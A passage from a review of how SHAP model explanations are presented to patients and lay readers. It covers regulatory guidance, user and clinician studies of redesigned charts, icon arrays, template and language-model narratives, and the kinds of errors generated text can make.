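The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses understanding more directly. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on the transparency of machine-learning medical devices. The principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They list patients among the possible audiences and recommend designing the information around the people who will use it. A SHAP chart could help explain the logic but would leave out most of the rest. The principles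 are not binding, so a patient can't use them to demand an explanation.

### Legal experts look at SHAP

State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge SHAP and two rival methods against the GDPR. They contacted about 30 specialists, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews. The experts imagined advising a bank whose model had rejected a customer's loan application. Each saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole and two of three kinds of explanation for the customer's case.

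The experts generally thought an average person would find the overall SHAP chart unclear and of little help in contesting a decision, since it contained nothing about the customer. One suspected it would mislead people into thinking moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve their chances. This is the same error as expecting a SHAP value to predict the effect of a change.

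Eight experts who saw SHAP charts for the individual customer split about evenly on whether the charts were clear and whether they would help someone contest the decision. A small majority said the charts gave too little information about the reasons. The experts agreed more strongly that the charts were inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert found them "too difficult for me", and others thought plain text would suit an average consumer better.

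Counterfactual explanations, which gave examples of changes that would have led to approval, did slightly better in one respect, as a small majority of the six experts who saw them thought they would help a customer contest the decision. Most still considered them unclear to an average consumer. State and colleagues didn't conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

The study had so few experts that one person could decide a majority, and it included none of the customers who would have to read the explanations. It also came out before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Still, even specialists in this area of law found the charts hard to read. One expert in the interviews called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product", which is probably the fairest description of a SHAP chart given to a patient.

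### Can the patient use it?

Ankolekar proposes that hospitals and regulators should ask whether a patient can use an explanation, rather than whether the patient received one. A useful explanation could cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how certain the recommendation is and what that means in practice, the system's main limitations, which might include worse performance for some groups of people, and the alternatives. Someone would then check whether the patient could answer questions about these points.

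A SHAP chart supplies none of the four. From an explanation that covered them all for the depression model, Cynthia might learn that her result is above the level at which her clinic offers a referral, how many women with similar results develop depression, how reliable the model is for women like her, and what she could do instead. That would address the confusion about 30% far better than a SHAP chart does. But a designer who followed the list exactly would leave out personal risk factors, which were among the things patients most clearly asked to see.

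The proposal has an advantage over asking patients whether they are satisfied, because people can feel that they understand a chart when they don't. But it hasn't been tested, and much depends on the questions. Cynthia could correctly name the recommendation, its reliability and her other options, and still believe that stopping a medicine with a long red bar would lower her risk. If the explanation includes SHAP values, the test also needs a question about that misreading.

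## Do redrawn charts and added context help?

People like SHAP explanations better when designers reword them and add context, but there is only weak evidence that these changes improve understanding. In an experiment, lay users who were given added context averaged about one more correct answer out of 22, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most of the other evidence comes from students or from hospital staff, who told researchers what they preferred.

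### The older smoker's chart, before and after

The standard waterfall plot for the older smoker has a baseline labelled E[f(X)] = −2.2, a bar of 0.46 log-odds marked "smk_cur = 1", and a bar of 0.89 log-odds for age.

A redrawn chart could have the title "Your predicted risk is 30%" and begin with a grey block 10 points long, labelled "Starting point: the risk for a younger non-smoker". Two coloured blocks would follow, "Smoking: +7 points" under the heading "Things you may be able to change" and "Age: +13 points" under "Things you can't change". A note would explain that the coloured blocks divide up the difference in predicted risk between the patient and the younger non-smoker, and that the prediction for a non-smoker of the patient's age might not be 7 points lower than the patient's.

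This version uses four common design changes. Three more become useful when a model has many features or uses medical measurements.

| Change | Mistake it aims to prevent |
|---|---|
| Plain names | Guessing what "smk_cur" means |
| Percentage points instead of log-odds | Reading +0.46 as 46%, or as half a point |
| A stated baseline | Thinking smoking makes up 7/30 of the risk, or that a missing age bar means age doesn't matter |
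| Separating what a person can and can't change | Looking for something to do about age |
| Fewer features | Losing track among many small bars |
| Grouping related features | Overlooking a factor because several small bars share its effect |
| Normal ranges beside the patient's values | Thinking a blue bar means a healthy value |

Some of these changes can cause new problems. A few participants in the user study behind *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations for non-experts, suggested hiding every feature below a cut-off. This would shorten the explanation, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that the 100 participants in Narayanan and colleagues' 2018 study were less satisfied with longer explanations. But if the cut-off hides twelve features worth half a point each, the chart leaves out 6 points, nearly as much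 as smoking, so it still needs a merged bar showing their total.

Related features are easy to group into one bar because SHAP values can be added together, but large effects in opposite directions can nearly cancel out. If high blood pressure adds 6 points to a prediction and a recent fall in blood pressure subtracts 5, a single bar for blood pressure shows +1 and looks unimportant. Designers can let readers expand the group to see the separate effects, but readers who do so have more to read.

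Normal ranges matter because SHAP compares a patient with a reference group, whose members may be unwell. Suppose a linear model adds 0.2 points of risk for each unit of blood pressure, and the reference group is the patients of a heart clinic, whose average is 160. A patient with a blood pressure of 150 gets a blue bar of −2 points, although 150 is high by medical standards. Printing the normal range beside the value would show that it is high, but the patient might then wonder why a high value lowers the risk. The chart would also need a note that "lower" means lower than for the average patient at the clinic.

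It can be hard to decide which factors a patient can change. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, class laboratory tests as modifiable and age and sex as unmodifiable. But an internist interviewed by Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, pointed out that nobody can directly influence NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart.

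Putting changeable features first may also encourage people to treat SHAP values as advice. One participant in *EUCA* saw that body weight had a higher importance score than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. The score doesn't show whether changing their diet would improve their health more than exercise would, and exercise can affect weight too.

### A test with lay users

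In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested added context on 80 adults aged 18 to 35 who knew little about AI or insurance. In a supervised laboratory session, participants advised a fictional customer about the price a website had quoted for her car insurance. SHAP values showed how much each feature raised or lowered the price.

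Every version of the page showed each feature on its own card, with a plain name, an icon and the effect on the price, in green for a reduction and red for an increase. The experiment therefore can't show whether these cards help.

Half the participants also got three kinds of context. An introduction explained how the model set the price and how to read the cards. Each card had a comment from an insurance expert on how the feature it showed can affect prices in general. An extra card explained that the model didn't use Marianne's gender, although the website had asked for it.

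The team also let half the participants, including half of those with context, explore the explanation. These participants could sort the cards, for example so that features Marianne could change came first, and look up the price for other values of a feature.

Everyone marked each of 22 statements "true", "false" or "I don't know", with the page still in front of them. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

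| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Cards with context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Cards with exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Cards with both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Participants given context averaged 15.49 correct answers, compared with 14.34 for those without it. If context had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from no gain to just over two extra correct answers. Context had a much clearer effect on satisfaction, raising it from 3.96 to 4.68. Exploration also raised satisfaction, from 4.11 to 4.53, but didn't increase the number of correct answers.

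Some of the gain in understanding may have come from context that contained the answers. One kind of statement was about which information the model used, and the gender card covered that. The others were about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and whether it would have the same effect for someone else. None of them tested whether people expect a change in a feature to move the price by the amount on its card, just as a patient might expect quitting smoking to lower their risk by 7 points.

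Bove and colleagues suspect that part of the rise in satisfaction is specific to insurance. People often see insurers as secretive, so they may welcome any explanation of a price. The study was also too small to show which of the three kinds of context helped most.

### What hospital staff asked for

Barda and colleagues held three focus groups in which they showed five designs for a SHAP display to 21 nurses and doctors from a children's intensive care unit. The displays explained a model that used 146 features to estimate a child's risk of dying in hospital. Some designs showed features individually, and others grouped all those derived from the same test or vital sign. One design gave the risk as odds, and the rest gave it as a probability. One used a force plot, and the others used a tornado plot, which is a bar chart with the longest bars at the top.

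Staff preferred percentages and grouped features, which took less effort to read, and they wanted simpler feature names. The final design changed "Cr change from min > 0.35" to "Cr has increased since minimum value". Cr stands for creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. The new name is clearer for a nurse but would still puzzle most patients.

Participants asked for a more prominent baseline because a predicted risk of 40% worried them more if they knew the usual risk was 2%. They also wanted to see treatments. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, can push up a child's predicted risk, but the score is much less alarming if doctors have sedated the child. The model didn't include medication, so redrawing its SHAP values could not have shown whether a child was sedated.

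Barda and colleagues' final design shows the predicted and baseline risks as percentages at the top. Below them is a tornado plot of grouped features, and hovering over a group shows the features in it. The researchers dropped the force plot because some participants found it confusing, although opinions on the format were mixed. They didn't test whether anyone understood the final design better than the earlier ones.

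Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned system to warn of sudden worsening of heart failure. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction, which used seven blood measurements, and 12 of the 15 ranked the SHAP bar chart first. Several participants found the chart's axis labels and units unclear until an interviewer explained them, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is."

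Participants suggested adding lines for normal or threshold values, and one nurse said normal ranges would make the chart complete. Some also wanted to see changes over time, because a steep rise in a measurement can matter more than its current level. The participants interpret such measurements as part of their job. Patients presumably need the ranges even more, but we can't tell from these interviews whether they would understand them.

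Four participants thought the SHAP chart could help in conversations with patients, and two had doubts. The study recorded opinions after a short introduction and didn't test understanding. One of the interviewers had helped develop the system, which may have made participants more polite about it.

### New charts tested on students and graduates

A more radical option is to replace the bars. In *Petal-X* (2024), Rojo, Lamqaddam and colleagues draw a person's risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years as a flower with four petals, for age, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol. The risk comes from SCORE2, a formula that European guidelines recommend. SCORE2 is too complicated to draw directly, so the flower shows a simple sum that approximates it. For men, in percentage points, the sum is:

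$$\text{risk} = 8.2\,z_{\text{age}} + 6.1\,z_{\text{pressure}} + 4.1\,z_{\text{smoking}} + 2.0\,z_{\text{cholesterol}}$$

Each $z$ runs from 0 for the best value on the chart to 1 for the worst. The number in front of $z$ sets the petal's width and the square root of $z$ sets its length, so the petal's area is proportional to the points the factor adds. For a 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140 and mid-range cholesterol, age adds 4.9 points, blood pressure 3.1, smoking 4.1 and cholesterol 1.0, for a total of 13.1%.

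These contributions are easier to interpret than SHAP values. The baseline is zero, so they add up to the whole risk. If the man were a non-smoker, the sum would fall by exactly the 4.1 points in the smoking petal. However, the flower explains the simple sum, not SCORE2. For men, the two differ by 1.1 percentage points on average. For women, the best-fitting sum gives cholesterol a maximum of 0.4 points, but the flower shows 1.1 because each petal is made of whole lobes and must have at least one.

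The experiment compared the flower with the standard score chart, a grid of coloured cells with a risk printed in each. The participants were 88 healthcare students in Slovenia, mostly in the final year of a nursing degree; 50 used the flower and 38 used the grid. The students had to say which changeable factor contributed most and least to a patient's risk, and which of two changes, such as stopping smoking or lowering blood pressure, would reduce it more. The flower saved a median of 10.2 seconds on the first task and 4.1 seconds on the second. Rojo and colleagues write that the flower "outperforms" the grid on such tasks, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant.

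Students' answers for the total risk were off by an average of 5.37 percentage points with the flower and 2.74 with the grid. The team had deliberately left the total off the flower to test how well people could judge it from the petals' area, but printing it would be an easy fix.

Another proposal keeps the SHAP values but shows how they vary between people. In the invented model, with the younger non-smoker as the baseline, smoking gets 7 points for an older smoker and 4 for a younger one. A chart showing that range would make readers less likely to think that smoking always adds 7. Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap* (2021), built a display of this kind for loan applications. In a table, each applicant's features were coloured by their SHAP values, and box plots beside it showed the spread of each feature's SHAP values across many applicants. Orange circles marked unusual cases, and short texts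 explained the parts of the display.

Sixteen graduates explored the display for 10 to 15 minutes. Four had worked with machine learning, and only six already knew how to read a box plot. On average, they rated their understanding at 4.07 out of 7, where 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others. They then predicted the model's output for six applications, and six of the 16 did worse than expected from random guessing. No comparison group used ordinary SHAP charts, so the study can't show whether the display helped.

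*Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025) first tested the standard charts on 11 people with a background in mathematics or statistics. Those given a bar chart classified 40.6% of patients correctly, those given a beeswarm plot 37.5%, and those given a waterfall plot 25%. These differences were not statistically significant. The waterfall group was the least likely to report low confidence, despite having the lowest score.

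Cunha then worked with three visualization researchers to design four new charts for a model that approves loans. One is a plain bar chart of SHAP values, and another shows where the applicant's values fall among everyone else's. A third adds how often the model was right or wrong for people with similar values, which SHAP's own charts leave out. Cunha reports that the new charts were more effective than the standard ones in an evaluation with people from various backgrounds.

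### Icon arrays and added risk

Another way to draw the 30%, taken from research on communicating medical risks, is an icon array. This is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with some coloured to show how many people are affected. For the older smoker, 30 of the 100 would be coloured. Tiede, Ripke and colleagues (2020), in *When Does the Incremental Risk Format Aid Informed Medical Decisions?*, cite several earlier studies in which icon arrays improved people's understanding of risks.

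Colouring the same figures by cause, with 10 for the baseline, 7 for smoking and 13 for age, would mislead readers because each figure stands for a person. The picture would seem to show that seven people became ill because they smoked and that 23 would still be ill if nobody did. The model predicts 20 for older non-smokers, and the gap of three arises because SHAP assigns half of the shared risk to age. Negative SHAP values are even harder to draw, since a medication with a value of −1 point would need a figure for minus one person.

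Icon arrays usually show the difference between two total risks as two grids, such as one for people taking a drug and one for people taking a placebo, and leave readers to subtract. The incremental risk format highlights only the additional people affected. If 30 in 100 people feel sick on the drug and 20 in 100 do on the placebo, it highlights 10.

Tiede and colleagues tested both formats on online workers rather than patients. Their first study had 99 participants, but the analysis of knowledge covered only the 69 who returned for a memory test two days later. Of these, people who had seen the incremental format scored 65%, compared with 78% for those who had seen separate grids. Participants also found the incremental format less accessible and less attractive.

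The second study gave 222 people eight rounds of practice with invented medicines. In the first round, the incremental format was again worse for exact numbers. By the end, it matched the other format on exact numbers and in people's ratings, and it had become better for questions about the overall message, such as which medicine was best. Feedback on answers raised scores in both formats by similar amounts.

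These grids compared a drug with a placebo, so the additional cases could reasonably count as effects of the drug. A grid comparing the older smoker with an older non-smoker would show 10 additional cases, not the 7 in the SHAP chart, and quitting might not prevent all of them.

Practice may also help people read SHAP charts. In the house-price experiments by Collaris and colleagues, rearranging the parts of the waterfall and force plots made no notable difference, but people did better with a force plot after using another chart. An experiment that shows a new design only once could therefore underestimate it. First-attempt results still matter for a patient who sees a risk chart at a single appointment, though someone who checks an app every week has time to learn.

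## Do written explanations help?

People usually rate a SHAP explanation as clearer when it comes with text, but few studies have checked whether they understand it better, and the results conflict. In a test about credit decisions, lay users answered more questions correctly with text than with a chart. In a test about heart disease, the text that people rated most understandable led to the most mistakes. Neither study recruited patients.

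### Filling in a template

The simplest way to turn a table of SHAP values into text is to use a template, a sentence with gaps for software to fill. The software sorts the features by the size of their SHAP values, chooses "raises" for a positive value and "lowers" for a negative one, and inserts the numbers. For the older smoker, the result might be:

> The model predicts a risk of 30% for you. The starting point is 10%, its prediction for a younger non-smoker. Your age raises the prediction by 13 percentage points, and your smoking raises it by 7.

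With a template, the numbers in the text are right if the table is right, and every patient gets the same wording and warnings. But someone has to write phrases for every feature in advance, and for a model with 32 features the template would produce 32 nearly identical sentences. Cedro and Martens (2026) say in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* that templates are easy to control but often sound rigid, while language models write more fluently but are harder to control and sometimes make things up.

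Templates can produce short narratives as well as lists of numbers. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) used fixed rules to write narratives about heart disease risk from a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction by checking one feature after another. The software joined the conditions on the path to the patient's prediction with "and". Any conditions that seemed to point the other way came last, after "even if". For example, an invented patient, Mr Bender, was at high risk because his weight wasn't healthy and he drank more than a certain amount, "even if" he wasn't a heavy smoker and didn't have high cholesterol.

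### Asking a language model to write it

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text in response to instructions called a prompt. ContextualSHAP, the software by Dwiyanti and colleagues, builds the prompt for the developer and adds the resulting text to a SHAP chart. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, use a similar method to write what they call SHAPstories. For the older smoker, the process would have five steps:

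1. List the features, the patient's values and the SHAP values in a table. One row might contain "smk_cur", 1 and +7. ContextualSHAP also sends a picture of the chart.
2. Add plain names and descriptions, so that "smk_cur" becomes "smoking" and 1 becomes "current smoker". ChatGPT could work out that "MedInc" meant median income if it had some background about the data, but Dwiyanti and colleagues still recommend describing each feature.
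3. Specify the reader. ContextualSHAP has a "general" setting for everyday language and an "expert" setting for specialists, and the developer can also choose the language of the text.
4. Set limits on what the text may claim. ContextualSHAP's "guard prompt" includes a reminder that the result is a prediction and not a diagnosis, and that a doctor should help interpret it. It also defines E[f(X)] and f(x), because ChatGPT sometimes confused the baseline with the patient's prediction in early trials. For the older smoker, the developer should also rule out any claim that quitting would lower the risk by 7 points.
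5. Ask for a draft of a certain length and form. Martens and colleagues told GPT-4 to write no more than eight sentences, cover only the features with the largest SHAP values and finish with a summary.

With GPT-4o, ContextualSHAP took about 15 seconds and cost about two cents per explanation. The text goes straight to the reader unless the developer adds a check. A language model can misreport SHAP values or add its own assumptions, and *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes ways to measure both problems.

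Martens and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt whether the prediction had turned out to be correct. This wouldn't work for patients, because nobody knows the outcome yet when a patient receives a risk prediction.

### A list and a narrative

The template text for the older smoker is a list of contributions. A short narrative based on the same table could be:

> The model predicts a risk of 30% for you, compared with 10% for a younger person who doesn't smoke. Your age and your smoking both raise the prediction, and age accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 20-point difference. These figures describe the model's prediction. They don't show how much your risk would fall if you stopped smoking.

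A patient reading the list has to subtract 10 from 30, compare 13 with 7, and realise that 13 and 7 are parts of the difference, not of the whole risk. The narrative gives the results of those steps. Its closing warning is also useful, but a template could include it just as easily.

The most useful sentence for this patient would probably be "For a non-smoker of your age, the model predicts 20%." The SHAP table doesn't contain that figure, so the developer would have to get it from the prediction model and add it to the prompt. Otherwise, a language model asked to discuss quitting would have to omit the figure or invent one.

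### How people rate the text

Dwiyanti and colleagues tried ContextualSHAP on a model they had trained on 608 people's records to predict liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. For a person with a predicted probability of 76%, the text went through nine blood tests one by one. It described AST as a liver enzyme and the person's level of 324 as much higher than normal, and gave the SHAP value of +0.30. Hospital staff interviewed about SHAP charts asked for this sort of context. SHAP doesn't supply the comparison with a normal level, so the language model must get it from the prompt or its general knowledge.

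Five lay people aged 24 to 39 and two doctors rated three versions on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT wrote the generic text after being given the chart and the instruction "Explain this SHAP visualization."

| Version | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

These scores measure perceived understanding. One of the five questions asked whether combining text and pictures had helped, so it didn't apply to the chart alone. On the other four questions, the lay averages were 1.55, 2.5 and 3.2. The improvement is large, but even the best version scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. Lay participants gave that version 3.8 for their confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning, and 2.6 for its relevance to their own knowledge and background.

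With so few participants, one enthusiastic person could noticeably change the average. Dwiyanti and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Some lay participants said it helped to have the text in their native language, which a language model can easily provide. The doctors saw little difference between the two texts and wanted shorter ones.

A much larger survey found a smaller benefit. Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, compared SHAP charts with "data stories" about predicted house prices in Boston. Each story followed a pattern called "And, But, Therefore", which introduced the prediction and the reader's question, then gave the features behind the prediction, and then drew a conclusion. A template supplied most of the text, and a language model wrote only the concluding remarks. The stories also included SHAP charts, so the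 survey tested the effect of adding text to a chart.

Non-experts saw both versions in random order and rated them from 1 to 5. Of the 379 questionnaires analyzed, 188 were about why the model hadn't predicted a different price, and 191 were about what would happen if some features changed.

| Share of respondents who agreed | Story | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand ("why not" questions) | 76.1% | 66.0% |
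| Easy to understand ("what if" questions) | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Useful ("why not" questions) | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Useful ("what if" questions) | 85.3% | 75.9% |

Respondents rated the stories only about 0.15 points higher for ease of understanding on the five-point scale. They also rated the stories easier to remember, significantly so for "why not" questions, but the survey didn't test anyone's memory.

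The stories could also introduce a new misreading. In one, the number of rooms lowered the predicted price by $1,770, which the text described as 30.41% of the "total contribution". That total adds up the sizes of all the SHAP values and ignores their signs. The patient in the primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues had SHAP values of +2, +4 and −1, so under the same rule medication, at −1, would account for 14% of the total. A patient could easily take this to mean that the medication caused 14% of the risk, when it lowered the prediction.

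### Advice for people in pain

Few of these studies involve people reading about their own health. In one exception, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) recruited 262 people online who had had chronic pain for at least three months during the previous three years. Participants entered details of a recent painful episode into an app, including how they felt and what they did. The app then recommended exercises or information and explained why.

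The recommendations came from rules written with specialists in ergonomics and injury prevention. The explanations didn't use SHAP, but the visual one highlighted the themes in a person's answers that had led to the advice, much as a SHAP chart shows which features mattered. The written one described how those themes related to the advice. For example, someone who had felt frightened might read that negative emotions can make pain feel worse and that mindfulness may help.

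Each participant first used the app with either text or visuals, and then used it again with both. The combination was the choice of 83.7% of those who started with visuals and 73.7% of those who started with text, so adding text seemed to matter more than adding visuals. Participants said the visuals were quick to scan but lacked detail, and some saw them only as a summary of what they had entered, not as an explanation.

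Participants' ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness, satisfaction and usefulness barely changed with the combination, and only the increase in usefulness was significant. People who enjoy hard thinking rated the combination slightly lower than the single format for trust, transparency and usefulness, although most of them still preferred it. Everyone saw the combination second, so practice with the app may have affected the ratings.

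The study didn't measure understanding. Szymanski and colleagues say future research should, citing their earlier work, in which lay users preferred the explanations they did worse with, without realizing it. The cancer study by Rago and colleagues also didn't establish whether people understood sentences better than a chart.

### Tests with right answers

Martens and colleagues did test comprehension. They asked 68 lay participants to act as bank employees looking at a model's decisions about loan applicants. Each participant answered four questions using SHAP charts and four using SHAPstories.

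| Question | Story | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reason for the decision? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you approve the loan? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

For the loan question, the percentages show how often participants made the same decision as the model, which isn't necessarily the right one. On the other three questions, participants averaged 72% with stories and 48% with charts. They took about 11% longer with the stories.

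This is the best evidence that text can improve understanding of SHAP output, but nearly all of the gain comes from two questions. The biggest difference was on the question about choosing a summary, and GPT-4 had been prompted to end each story with one. People given a chart had to work out a summary themselves before they could recognise the right answer. Giving readers the main point is a benefit of text, and patients would presumably welcome it, but this result doesn't show that they could use the explanation for anything else.

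The question about changing two features is more troubling because, like the trick question in the house-price experiment by Collaris and colleagues, it asks for something that SHAP values can't reliably show. Martens and colleagues marked answers against the model's actual behaviour, so a reader could score a point by assuming that a feature with a positive SHAP value always raises the prediction. The stories may have encouraged that assumption in cases where it happened to give the right answer. The difference is also less certain than it looks. The reported 2.9% probability of such a result by chance comes from a test for an advantage for stories only. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 6%.

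Each question also used a different loan applicant, so some cases may simply have been easier than others.

An earlier survey by the same team gave 66 lay people stories explaining predictions about a football award and a student's maths result, without SHAP charts for comparison. They found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of ratings, and agreed that it made them more confident in their understanding in 79.7%. The survey didn't test whether that confidence was justified, so these favourable opinions are little evidence that the stories improved understanding. Of 36 data scientists who also saw the SHAP values, only 38.9% felt more confident with a story themselves, but 91.7% expected it to make a general audience more confident.

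The heart disease study in Aberdeen compared people's ratings with their mistakes. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed 49 online participants five explanations of predictions for patients. One was a bulleted list of the features with positive SHAP values, from largest to smallest. The other four were narratives written from decision trees. Two of these gave only the rule that applied to the patient, and two also gave all the model's rules for high risk.

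After reading each explanation, participants ticked the features they thought mattered to the model. The researchers counted how many features each person wrongly ticked or left out. Participants also rated how well they understood what the model would do for another patient, on a scale converted to 0–1.

| Explanation | Rated understanding | Features wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted SHAP list | 0.66 | 12% |
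| Patient's rule, simpler case | 0.71 | 7% |
| Patient's rule, harder case | 0.67 | 13% |
| All high-risk rules, simpler case | 0.72 | 19% |
| All high-risk rules, harder case | 0.74 | 30% |

The text with the highest rating produced the most errors. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, so people didn't clearly prefer that text, but their ratings didn't show that they were getting nearly a third of the features wrong. A hospital that chose between these texts by asking people how well they understood them could easily have picked the one that produced the most errors.

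The scoring partly explains the errors. For the explanations with all the rules, the correct answer included every feature in the tree, even those that played no part in the patient's prediction. Someone who ticked only the features relevant to that patient would have lost marks for a reasonable answer. Other errors came from the wording. Participants mixed up several measures of cholesterol, and around half or more of the participants left out features that came after "even if". The phrase apparently made those features seem irrelevant, although the model had checked them.

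For the simpler case, the short narrative and the SHAP list came from the same tree. Participants made fewer errors with the narrative (7%, compared with 12% for the list), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Everyone also saw the SHAP list first, so they had less practice when they read it. Most participants were under 30, decades younger than the patients in the examples.

None of these studies gave patients right-or-wrong questions about a written explanation. Szymanski and colleagues recruited people with experience of the condition but collected only opinions, while the two comprehension tests used members of the public reading about strangers. A suitable test would give patients the same SHAP values as a chart, a list or a narrative, and ask what each number meant and whether they could use it to predict the effect of changing that factor.

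### What clinicians prefer

Two studies of health professionals also favour text, but they are only indirect evidence about patients. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about invented cases before and after receiving advice from a computer system. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Those who accepted it more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

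Doctors may well find an explanation in familiar medical terms easier to use, but they can accept advice without understanding it. Patients also lack the knowledge that makes those terms familiar.

In *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated explanations for a model that estimates psychosis risk from interview transcripts. The usual SHAP bar chart, which showed the effect of individual words, scored 2.18 out of 5 for interpretability. Adding up the SHAP values for each symptom, such as unusual feelings of guilt, and drawing one bar per symptom raised the score to 3.71 without any text. A chart of symptoms with a written summary scored highest, at 4.32.

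Most of the improvement therefore came from grouping words into symptoms that clinicians already knew, and less came from the text. Three text-only versions scored between 4.08 and 4.25, too close to the combined version for 28 people's ratings to show which was best. Patients might also benefit from familiar groups, but they wouldn't necessarily recognise the same ones. Fong and colleagues plan to include patients' views in future versions.

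### Does it have to be a story?

Cedro and Martens argue that converting SHAP values into sentences isn't enough. They call a list such as the older smoker's template text a "description", and believe people need a "narrative" that connects the features and shows why the model made its prediction. They think a good narrative has a continuous structure, states causes and effects explicitly, reads fluently and uses varied words. They cite research on ordinary reading in which connecting words helped people read faster, remember more and understand better.

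They also propose seven automatic measures of how narrative a text is. One of them uses perplexity, a number that rises as a language model gets worse at predicting the words in a text. If a text has a continuous structure, shuffling its sentences should make it much less predictable:

$$\text{continuous structure rate} = \frac{\text{perplexity after shuffling} - \text{original perplexity}}{\text{original perplexity}}$$

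Reordering the sentences raised perplexity by 52% (from 15.10 to 22.89) for a narrative about a credit decision, and by 40% (from 4.65 to 6.49) for a list of the same SHAP values. As expected, sentence order mattered more in the narrative. These measures can sort texts by style, but they involve no readers, so a high score doesn't show that anyone understood the explanation.

A more basic difficulty is that SHAP values don't form a story. In the credit narrative, the model begins with the size of the loan and then turns to the applicant's age, but SHAP averages over every possible order, so no feature comes first. A similar text for the older smoker might be "The model starts with your smoking, which takes your risk from 10% to 17%. Your age then raises it to 30%." The numbers add up, but the model doesn't predict 17% for anyone. The Aberdeen narratives avoid this problem because a decision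 tree does check features in sequence.

Causal language carries a bigger risk. "Your risk is 7 points higher because you smoke" could describe the model's arithmetic or the patient's body, and most patients would probably think it describes their body. "The model's prediction is higher partly because you smoke" is safer, though less natural. Language models may also add causes to make a story plausible. One SHAPstory explained a model's prediction that a student in poor health would fail maths. GPT-4 wrote that the student's health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics", but the SHAP values contained no information about focus. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong.

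This could hurt a patient in a case like the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, where insulin was only a proxy for diabetes. A list would correctly show that insulin raised the model's prediction. A language model asked for a convincing account of cause and effect might also describe how insulin damages the kidneys, which would give the patient a reason to stop taking it.

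## Does the written version say what the SHAP output says?

The written version usually matches the SHAP output, but not reliably enough to give patients generated text that nobody has checked. In one 2026 experiment, 30 of 100 explanations from a language model differed from the SHAP table in at least one detail, and repeated checking and rewriting cut this to 3. Such checks can't show whether a reason the language model added is true, or whether the prediction is right.

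Researchers call a text faithful if it matches the SHAP output, with nothing changed or invented. The older smoker has a predicted risk of 30% and a baseline of 10%, with SHAP values of 13 points for age and 7 for smoking. A text about this patient could go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Flawed sentence | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "Smoking lowers the prediction by 7 points." | "Smoking raises the prediction by 7 points." |
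| Wrong rank | "Smoking contributes most, followed by age." | "Age contributes most, followed by smoking." |
| Wrong value | "You used to smoke, which raises the prediction." | "You smoke, which raises the prediction." |
| Omitted feature | "Your prediction is above the baseline because of your age." | "Your prediction is above the baseline because of your age and your smoking." |
| Invented reason | "Smoking raises the prediction because it has narrowed your arteries." | "Smoking raises the prediction by 7 points." |
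| Unsupported causal claim | "Stopping smoking will lower your risk by 7 points." | "Smoking accounts for 7 of the 20 points between the baseline and your prediction." |
| Confused baseline | "The model predicts a risk of 10% for you." | "The model predicts a risk of 30% for you. The baseline is 10%." |

If the written version gets a feature's sign wrong, the patient could think that smoking protects them, whereas swapping the order of two features with nearly equal SHAP values would do little harm. The text can also invent a reason that is true in general but isn't in the SHAP output. Smoking does narrow arteries, for example, but nothing in the SHAP table shows that this has happened to this patient. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that fluent text can also turn a feature's share of a prediction into a claim about causes.

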